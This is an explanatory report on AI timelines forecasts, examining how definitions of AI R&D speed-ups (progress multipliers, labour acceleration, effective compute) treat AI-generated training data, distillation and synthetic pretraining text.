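# AI R&amp;D speed-ups and other sources of AI progress in forecasts of AI timelines

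## Where AI progress comes from and what forecasters try to predict

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, such as being able to do all the programming at the company that builds it. Many detailed forecasts allow for a feedback effect, in which AI systems that get better at AI research and development (AI R&D) help people build the next systems sooner. AI R&D is the work of designing, coding, running and interpreting the research that produces better AI systems. How much sooner the next systems arrive depends partly on how good the current ones are at research and partly on what a forecaster counts as help.

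Suppose a company has a model write a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, discards those with wrong answers, and trains the model's successor on the rest. The successor turns out much better at mathematics. This could count as AI speeding up AI research, because without the model the company would have had to hire people to write the solutions and would probably have settled for far fewer. It could also count as research done entirely by people, since they picked the problems, designed the filter and ran the training, while the model supplied training data. The best-known forecasts lean towards the second view and include uses like this in the ordinary pace of progress, the baseline against which they measure any speed-up.

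### Compute, algorithms and data

Developers have two broad ways to make a more capable model. They can train it with more computing power (compute), or they can improve the software so that the same compute yields more capability. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This reduction can come from better algorithms or better data. For example, the field improved its algorithms when it moved from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers can improve the data by filtering low-quality examples out of a training set. Either kind of improvement shifts the curve to the left on a graph of capability against training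 compute.

Effective compute puts hardware and software on one scale:

*effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better software since a reference date*

Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10^25 FLOP and this year's with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Between the two, its researchers halved the compute needed to reach any given capability. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because last year's methods would have needed that much compute to match it. This is four times the previous model's effective compute, with one doubling from additional compute and the other from better software.

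One weakness of the concept is that "the same capability" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a test for it. This is one reason the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now displays its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Another weakness is that the efficiency gain may vary with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few old ones whose benefit grows with scale. Estimates of the yearly gain are therefore uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is around 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

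Software progress is hard to split into algorithms and data in practice, because a fall in required compute looks the same whichever one caused it. Researchers have long called the two together "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's newsletter now describes that name as probably a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from data. The million solutions count as data because they are synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI system produces instead of people writing or collecting it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also counts better synthetic data as a software advance, along with better training environments (tasks with an automatic way of scoring a model's attempts).

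*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats data as a separate input when modelling bottlenecks, alongside algorithmic efficiency and training compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind that model, guesses that modelling data properly would push his forecast dates back a bit, at least where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

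### How AI can improve later AI

AI can raise the capability of later AI by at least four routes.

- It can do research work: writing code, running experiments, suggesting what to try next. Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, have AI's share of the company's approved code rising from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026.
- It can produce or grade training data. A model can write examples for its successor, score the successor's answers, or serve as the stronger model that the successor learns to copy, which is called distillation.
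- It can improve chips, by helping engineers design better ones or make more of them. These gains usually wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.
- It can earn money. Customers pay for AI, and developers spend the revenue on more compute and more data for the next model.

The first two routes are fast, because a company can put an improved model back to work almost immediately. The last two are slow, and timelines models often leave them out. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of both chip research and the wider economy, so its forecasters adjust for them by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks that accounting for hardware would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything.

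The data route produces software progress, as research work does, and about as quickly. But it need not replace any labour that people were doing or would ever have done, so a forecaster who looks only for replaced labour will miss it.

### Three speed-ups

A claim that AI has made a laboratory "four times faster" could mean several things. The labour speed-up is how many times more productive AI makes researchers and engineers, before accounting for other bottlenecks. Forecasters call this coding uplift when it covers only software engineering. The speed-up of software progress is how many times faster algorithms and data improve, which forecasters measure with the progress multiplier. The speed-up of overall progress is how many times faster capability rises, including the contribution from growth in training compute.

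The gaps between them are large. In April 2026 Anthropic published a staff survey that put the productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what a true fourfold labour speed-up would do. Researchers need experiment compute (computing power for testing ideas, as distinct from training the final model) as well as working hours, and faster staff do not bring more of it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses this rough rule:

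*software speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45*

With experiment compute unchanged, the second factor is 1, and 4^0.55 comes to about 2.15. That is the software figure. Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, and the extra labour does nothing for the latter. Overall progress therefore speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75x. The same rule gives these figures for other labour speed-ups:

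| Labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.9x |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and across that range a 4x labour speed-up would yield an overall speed-up of between about 1.3x and 2.1x. It also doubted the 4x figure and put the real labour speed-up at around 1.55x.

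A better test was available by the autumn, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR said the true overall speed-up could be from 1.3x to 3x.

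Under Redwood Research's rule, a 12x labour speed-up would produce an overall speed-up of nearly 3x. So either the staff overestimated their own speed-up or bottlenecks limit progress more than the rule assumes. Overestimation seems likely to be at least part of the explanation. METR treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering informal polls and because an individual's speed-up can differ from the whole company's.

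In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates to derive an overall speed-up of 1.7x due to AI. They stress that this is much more significant than making employees 1.7x more productive, because, as the table shows, a 1.7x labour speed-up produces an overall speed-up of about 1.2x, and a 1.7x overall speed-up would take a labour speed-up of about 3.7x. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

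Overall AI progress can also speed up without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traces it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented this method, but AI contributed to the acceleration by generating training data. Developers train reasoning models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, keeping track of which attempts succeed.

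### The milestones and the people who forecast them

Forecasters of AI R&D usually try to predict when AI will take over some part of the work. *AI 2027* used the arrival of the superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define in *Timelines Forecast* as AI that meets two conditions. Using 5% of its compute, an AI company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers could run 15,000 agents, each doing in an average hour what takes that best engineer 30 hours. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

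The group has since switched to the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also requires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

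All of these milestones concern research labour. A model that was mediocre at coding but extremely good at making training data would reach none of them, no matter how much it sped up the development of its successors.

Four organisations produce much of the work in this area. The AI Futures Project makes the forecasts with the most detailed milestones. Tom Davidson of Forethought and Tom Houlden modelled how fast and how far AI could improve itself through software alone. Epoch AI supplies much of the data on compute and capabilities and has built its own model, GATE. METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, by how long they take humans, and the AI Futures Project built its earlier forecasts on those measurements. METR has also published a forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures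 Project's model has 33. Its author objects that changing just one of the 33 could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The field is small, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that many of the premises its members share remain hotly contested outside it.

Forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. In April 2025 the models behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder (the median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened). The rebuilt model of December 2025 gave 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed most of that delay to a change in how it modelled the automation of AI R&D, and said this change had shifted its views more than new evidence had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who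 leads the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues all judged that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on their view.

A government would have time to build new institutions if the forecast capabilities arrived in 2032, but would have to rely on existing ones if they arrived in 2027. Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up and would come too late if the work began only once the capabilities had arrived. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hurried restrictions that are overly broad or unenforceable. Governments also have no settled forecast to plan around. In the *International AI Safety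 Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

Laboratories track the same numbers because some of their safety commitments depend on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

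## How forecasts define a speed-up from AI R&D

To estimate how much AI speeds up a company's research, a forecaster has to compare the company with an imaginary version of it that has less AI. The estimate depends on how much AI the forecaster removes. For the company whose model wrote a million mathematics solutions, a forecaster could remove only the AI tools that its engineers use for coding, or could remove the solutions as well. Removing both gives a bigger speed-up because the imaginary company progresses more slowly, even though the real company is the same in both comparisons.

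### The progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, compares two versions of the leading AI company. One uses AI as normal to speed up its software progress, and the other cannot use any AI from after 2024 for that purpose. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks the second company would need to make as much software progress as the first makes in one week. The AI Futures Project now calls this quantity AI software R&D uplift.

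Each company is allowed to add about 1% to its computing power and to the size of its largest training run, and only to try out better algorithms. So the multiplier covers only software progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the second company the researchers and compute that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, would have had if past growth had continued without any automation of research. They did not use a real workforce because a company that fired half its researchers after automating their jobs would then look as if its AI had improved, since it would be compared with a smaller and slower group of people. A multiplier of 5 therefore does not mean that AI makes the company's present staff five times as productive.

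The multiplier accounts for faster researchers still having to wait for experiments to run, but not for good ideas getting harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland try to account for this in a separate estimate of human-only time, which is how long a step in capability would take if people did all the research.

### What the company without AI may still do

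In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the company without AI, where people do all the research, still use AI in what they call a "static role". The company can use AI in experiments and in training or designing the next model, such as through synthetic data generation or distillation. It can't use AI to improve the training or design process, or to help think of experiments, decide which to run first or carry them out.

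Some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because AI researchers need models to experiment on, and a ban on every use of AI would stop their research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also have a broader reason, as they want the speed-up to cover only activities like those that human researchers currently do. An AI that writes experiment code or helps decide which idea to try next is doing researchers' work. Researchers don't write out a million worked solutions, and a person could not replace the stronger model in distillation, so these uses of AI fall outside the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their clarifications seem inelegant and ask for better ones.

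For example, suppose a company using all its AI makes as much software progress in one week as it would make in six weeks with no AI at all, or in three weeks if AI could only generate training data. AI has sped up software progress sixfold in total, but the progress multiplier is 3 because the "human-only" baseline includes AI-generated training data. That baseline is twice as fast as the pace people could manage without AI.

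The rule allows models of any date to play a static role. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, they assume people can't use the superhuman coder for research but can have it write training data. A better model will usually write better data with the same instructions, so the human-only baseline can speed up as models improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoning about human-only time does not separate out this effect.

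### Six cases

The table sorts six uses of AI by the static-role rule.

| Use of AI | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generating solutions with a fixed recipe | Baseline | Synthetic data generation is a named example of a static role |
| Serving as the teacher in distillation | Baseline | Also a named example |
| Grading a successor's answers by a fixed standard | Baseline, probably | The AI has a set job inside training, though the appendix does not mention grading |
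| Inventing a better data recipe | Speed-up | This improves the training process |
| Coding new RL environments | Speed-up | This is engineering work that people do now |
| Choosing experiments | Speed-up | The appendix rules out help with ideas and priorities |

A "recipe" here means the whole procedure for making the data: which problems to use, how many attempts to collect, and what to throw away. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Willison (2025) quotes, described one such procedure in a comment about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Gwern thought much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for later models such as o3. When o1 reaches the right answer after a long search, the developer can cut the dead ends from the transcript and train the next model on the rest. This was an outsider's view of what OpenAI was doing. If it was right, o1 played a static role, and any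 gain o3 made from the transcripts belongs in the baseline, however large.

Now suppose a model proposes changing the procedure to drop all problems except those a successor gets right about half the time, because the successor learns most from those. This is a contribution to research, and the company without AI would have to make the discovery itself. The weeks its staff would need to do so are part of what the multiplier measures. After making the discovery, they could have a model carry out the new procedure, just as the first company does.

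The two cases are easy to tell apart when people write the recipe and a model follows it, but much harder when one system does both. A company might set up an agent that writes problems, checks which ones the successor fails, and writes more of that kind. People designed the loop, so one could say the agent follows a fixed recipe. But it also changes the training data in response to what it finds, much as a researcher would, and the static-role rule doesn't settle which description is right. The same difficulty arises in grading. A model that marks answers against criteria people wrote is in a static role, but it is improving the training process if it rewrites those criteria because the successor has learned to exploit them.

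Choosing experiments is the clearest example of work that counts towards the AI R&D multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into selecting experiments, which includes interpreting the results, and implementing them, which covers coding, running and monitoring. Both count towards the multiplier. They expect AI to take over implementation first, partly because code is easier to check than research judgement, which makes it easier to generate synthetic data for coding. On their account, then, AI-made data helps to produce the superhuman coder. That data is part of the baseline, although the coder's later research work counts as a speed-up.

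### The trouble with training environments

A training environment for reinforcement learning (RL) might consist of a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. A developer has a model try many such tasks and reinforces what worked.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed up software progress by listing what a company could do with abundant, cheap coding labor. It could move compute quickly between projects, run smaller experiments, waste less compute on bugs, and test more things in each experiment. The list doesn't include building training environments, but they later note, among possible adjustments, that superhuman coders could cheaply build richer, more varied and more difficult ones. They concede that this would not improve anybody's scientific understanding, but say it "still should count" because it would directly make the trained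 models smarter. They do not estimate the size of this effect, and their final multiplier of 5 is slightly below the 5.8 they got from the list alone.

There is a good case for their decision, because engineers currently write much of the code for environments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also treat this as human work elsewhere in the same forecast. In one of their scenarios for getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, the only thing missing is a set of new environments that teach research skills, and they guess that human engineers would take one to four years to design, build and test them. An AI that did this in a month would be saving human labour in the ordinary sense.

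But they give a different reason. They say that better environments count because such environments make models smarter. Synthetic data and distillation also make models smarter, and they put both in the baseline.

The difference between an RL environment and a dataset can also be very small. If a model writes a mathematics problem with a full solution, and the developer trains the successor on the text, this is synthetic data. If the model instead writes the same problem with a few lines of code that check the answer, and the successor practises on it, this is an RL environment. The model does nearly the same work for the same purpose in both cases, but the gain from the synthetic data goes into the baseline, while the gain from the environment goes into the speed-up. If the model makes a million of these environments from a template that people designed, it is hard to see how this differs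 from generating solutions with a fixed recipe.

The most natural way to fix the rule is to ask whether the AI is doing engineering or only filling in a template. A forecaster could then count a superhuman coder that designs a realistic simulation of a research team, but not a model that changes the numbers in an arithmetic exercise. Most real environments probably fall between these two, so forecasters would still have to make many judgement calls.

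### An objection to counting everything useful

One might try to avoid the judgement calls by measuring how useful AI is, regardless of how it helps. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed such a definition of the labour speed-up in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). An AI accelerates AI R&D labour by Y times if it is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AIs, as having its employees run Y times faster. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries and has a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to learn to use it well. It excludes hardware research, and the faster employees in the comparison have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.

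Redwood Research later expressed the same idea in working hours when it considered what Anthropic might mean by a 4x productivity gain. On that reading, Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff had no AI help but could work four times as many hours.

Greenblatt chose to measure labour rather than the speed of progress because he wanted a scale for discussing the risks from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), and needed to describe what an AI can do without also settling how research works. People who agree about an AI's abilities could still disagree about how much it speeds up progress, depending on how much they think compute limits research. By his rough estimate, an AI that accelerates labour 3x would speed up overall AI progress by 1.8x if compute did not hold researchers back at all, and by 1.4x if compute bottlenecks halved the gain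 to software.

A commenter under the post raised a problem with Greenblatt's definition. Developers rely heavily on other AIs to generate data and evaluate answers when they train reasoning models. The commenter was unsure whether a company whose employees think twice as fast, but cannot use earlier AIs for these purposes, could build an equally capable reasoning model on the same budget. The commenter thought it plausible that this kind of training would not work at all without AI. The company would then need another method, which might be so much worse that the employees' extra speed could not make up for it. In that case, whichever older model helped to train the first reasoning models was already accelerating R&D labour more than 2x under this definition.

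Hardly anyone would say that old model doubles a research staff's productivity, and the commenter concluded that the definition should change. The January 2023 baseline weakens the objection slightly, since the fast employees would have had some early chatbots to generate data with. But the objection probably still holds, because data from a much weaker model may be of little use.

Greenblatt replied that he meant AIs accelerating work that employees might do or would typically do. He pointed out that "using AI to generate data" includes any reinforcement learning, since the model trains on its own attempts. He would count only the cases in which employees would otherwise, or would typically, do the work, and he admitted that this made the definition less precise.

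Greenblatt's limit is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's reason for the static-role rule. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition starts with software progress and excludes uses of AI that don't resemble a researcher's job, while Greenblatt's starts with labour, and the reply excludes anything that was never labour.

A commenter in the thread replied that the definition could now fail in the opposite direction. A model might be only moderately good at the work people typically do, and so fall short of a 2x acceleration, yet still set off a rapid intelligence explosion by mass-producing very useful RL environments. The commenter did not think this very likely in the short term and accepted Greenblatt's limit as reasonable for now. They suggested an alternative test, which an AI would pass if it either accelerated the work humans would otherwise do by 2x or made overall AI progress more than 1.5x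 faster.

Whether the mass-produced environments would fall outside Greenblatt's definition depends on how one reads his reply. Suppose a company's engineers would have built 100 environments this year and an AI builds 100,000. On one reading, all 100,000 count because employees typically build environments. The engineers would then have to work enormously fast to be equally useful, so the objection largely fails. On the other reading, only the 100 that people would otherwise have built count. The AI has then saved the company a modest amount of engineering time, and the objection works.

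The most valuable uses of AI may well be tasks that no company would have paid people to do.

A comment on Redwood Research's blog argues that other measures, such as the share of work that AI does, don't account for how having AI changes what work a company does. Employees who worked several times faster would still write less code than ordinary employees with AI, because writing code by hand would take them longer. They would spend the extra time on other things.

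The either-or test would cover the mass-produced environments on both readings. The commenter was undecided about whether the test's second half should require AI to have caused the acceleration. With that requirement, somebody has to work out how much of an acceleration AI caused, but without it a company could pass the test by building more data centres.

### Narrower measures

Greenblatt also offered a simpler definition that counts only research engineering. Under this definition, an AI has an acceleration of X if using it to automate or speed up research engineering is as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. Researchers could in principle measure this with uplift trials, which compare people's work with and without AI. Greenblatt thought this definition was more straightforward in the short term but less meaningful in the longer term.

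METR (2026) works with a similarly narrow quantity that it calls serial researcher uplift, which is a researcher's output after AI divided by the output before. In METR's simplest model, research output depends on the amount of code a researcher produces and the amount of everything else:

*research output = (code)^β × (non-code work)^(1 − β)*

Here β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. If one assumes pessimistically that AI helps only with code, the second factor stays the same and cancels out:

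*uplift = (code after AI ÷ code before AI)^β*

If a researcher spends half their time coding, an AI that quadruples the amount of code gives an uplift of 4^0.5, or 2. This formula has no obvious place for the million mathematics solutions. They improve the next model without adding to the researcher's code, and they count as non-code work only if someone classifies them that way.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE instead divide software and hardware R&D into many tasks. They then forecast how much more effective compute it takes to go from an AI that automates 20% of the tasks to one that automates all of them. How these models treat AI-generated data depends on what counts as a task. Grading answers might count, since people have done it for years, but writing a million solutions probably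 wouldn't, since people never set out to do that themselves.

### Measures that ignore the source

A forecaster can avoid these problems by asking only whether AI progress gets faster. METR did this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The question was how likely it is that, at some point before 2029, effective compute will grow by as large a factor within two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years, and a "yes" would require another millionfold increase within two years.

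The survey's version of effective compute measures how much compute the developers of an earlier model would need to match a later one, if they had about three months to adapt their algorithms to the larger amount. If some of the later model's ability comes from data that only a newer AI could have written, the earlier developers would need extra compute to make up for it. That extra compute counts toward the total, just as it would if the improvement had come from a human researcher's idea.

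The survey also defines when two models perform equally well, based on how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge their relative economic value using benchmarks and other investigations. Earlier research often used a model's accuracy at predicting text, which misses improvements from later stages of training, including those behind reasoning models.

The respondents were eight experts and ten "superforecasters", who had been accurate in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. The median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that post-training, the stage after a model has learned from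 a large body of text, was the part most likely to accelerate rapidly. Developers use AI-generated attempts and AI grading heavily at this stage, so a forecast that counts all such uses in its baseline could leave out some of the acceleration the respondents had in mind.

METR also asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' forecast rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Assuming success at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, made little difference to either group's forecast, since many respondents already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

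The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The experts gave each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each a median below 0.5%. The gap did not close when the groups were asked to suppose a threefold acceleration.

These numbers deserve little weight as forecasts. There were only 18 respondents, some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR found signs that they had understood the concepts differently. They also answered before METR documented faster progress at Anthropic in 2026. The wording of the question is more useful than the answers, because it would cover an acceleration from mass-produced environments that Greenblatt's revised definition might miss. However, a "yes" would not show whether progress had tripled because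 AI had taken over research, because AI had become a very good source of training data, or because people had found a better training method.

Chan and colleagues also define their main concept, an intelligence explosion, by the pace of progress, but they require AI to be the cause. They define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They count better synthetic data and training environments as software advances, so an explosion that came mostly through better data would qualify.

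Their narrower concept of a software-driven intelligence explosion is less clear on this point. They require that automating AI R&D drive the explosion, and they describe the mechanism as a growing workforce, in which AI systems add to the company's research labour and this labour produces better AI systems. On this description, better synthetic data is one of the workforce's products. A model that helped its successor only by generating better data would speed up progress without adding researchers, and one could argue either way about whether it had automated R&D.

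Their proposals for government reporting would help distinguish the two situations. They suggest tracking both the pace of AI progress and the extent of automation to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Automation could be measured, for example, by the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. If the pace rose sharply while AI's share of the research stayed the same, AI-generated data would be one of the first explanations to check, along with growth in compute and new ideas from people.

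### What each definition counts

Where a source does not discuss data from a fixed recipe, the entry below follows from the wording of its definition.

| Definition | AI doing research work | AI-made data from a fixed recipe | Causes other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Yes | No, part of the baseline | No |
| Labour acceleration, as first written (Greenblatt) | Yes | Yes | No |
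| Labour acceleration, after the reply (Greenblatt) | Yes | Only where employees would otherwise or typically do the work | No |
| Research engineering only (Greenblatt) | Engineering only | No | No |
| Serial researcher uplift (METR) | Yes, as output per researcher | No, unless it counts as a researcher's output | No |
| Share of R&D tasks automated (Davidson's model and GATE) | Yes, including hardware research | Only if it is one of the tasks | No |
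| Threefold acceleration of effective compute (METR and the Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, as a software advance | No |
| Software-driven intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | Yes, software research only | Unclear | No |

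## How AI systems improve their successors through training data

The static-role rule lets a company without AI researchers keep using its best model to make training data, so a forecast's baseline includes any progress that comes from that data. How much progress the data adds, and whether it will add more as models improve, depends on how developers make the data.

AI systems can improve their successors' training data in five main ways. A model can produce outputs for its successor to copy, rewrite the text its successor first learns from, practise on problems that can be checked automatically, grade answers that can't be, or build new problems and checks. Developers usually combine several of these methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose later training used no new algorithms. DeepSeek focused on automated pipelines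 for making tasks and environments, and credits these pipelines with "essentially all" of the gains from that stage, though it also scaled up the amount of reinforcement learning.

### Distillation

Developers collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and train the new model, the student, to reproduce them. If they have access to the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, they can train the student to match those too, which provides more information than the chosen word alone. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step, so the student learns from its own mistakes. DeepSeek finished training V4.1-Flash this way with over 40 teachers, because its best models for different subjects came from different stages of development.

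Distillation requires running the teacher and training the student, which can take far less compute than creating the teacher. The classic example is DistilBERT, from 2019. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

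A student model that only copies its teacher can't do better than the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that, for a simplified kind of network, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error on the real task. Developers can somewhat exceed this limit by discarding the teacher's wrong answers, or by combining specialist teachers so that the student beats each specialist outside that specialist's field.

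*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a student model performs worse when its teacher is too capable relative to it. This seems to matter less in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that when one of two teachers was much stronger, it usually still produced the better student, at least on tasks where distillation worked at all.

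### Rewriting and generating pretraining text

A language model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers can stretch the supply by having a model rewrite web pages, for example as lists of questions and answers. The rewritten pages contain much the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. Developers can also give a model only a topic and ask it to write a textbook chapter, an approach that Microsoft's Phi models made well known in 2023.

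In the largest public experiment, training on web text rewritten by AI worked much better than training on text that AI wrote from scratch. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and AI-made text, and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on AI-made textbook-style text alone was notably worse.

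Kang and colleagues found that a larger model does not always write better text. They had models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters do the same rewriting. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote better text than the 3-billion-parameter model, but the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one and was consistently worse in one style.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found an even lower threshold. They had models of various sizes rewrite web pages, mixed the results half and half with good web text, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on each mixture. Training on the best existing web dataset gave an average benchmark score of 13.8. When the web pages were rewritten as mathematics problems, the score was 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter rewriting model, 15.3 with a 1-billion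 one and 14.8 with a 27-billion one. The pattern was similar when they trained larger models, up to 6.2 billion parameters. The one exception was a complicated instruction to plan before rewriting, where a 4-billion rewriting model did better than a 1-billion one.

This means the method needs little compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 14,700 GPU-hours, while an earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter writer model used about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens. But it also means that a developer gains little by upgrading the model that writes the data.

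The best share of AI-made text was about 30% in the experiment by Kang and colleagues and between 60% and 80% in the one by Niklaus and colleagues. The difference may come from what each group measured. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, and they warn that some of the benefit of rewriting could come from making training text look more like the benchmarks. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, which this resemblance wouldn't lower.

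### Model collapse

Early papers from 2023 and 2024 predicted that training each model entirely on the previous one's output would make the models worse. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) formalised the problem as "model collapse".

Sampling is part of the mechanism. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare fact, and a developer trains the next model on 10,000 documents that the current model wrote. Even if the current model reproduces the frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents mentions the fact. In that case, the next model doesn't learn the fact and can't pass it on. Errors, however, accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds some of its own.

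Kang and colleagues recount an early result in which a small model trained on children's stories collapsed when just 1% of its data was synthetic. In their own experiments, they saw no degradation from rewritten text, but textbook-style text showed the pattern that the early papers predicted. A likely reason for the difference is that rewriting starts from a page a person wrote, so new information keeps coming in.

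Their experiment covers only one generation, though, and the original worry was about many generations. Developers also rarely train on unfiltered output alone, where collapse is most likely.

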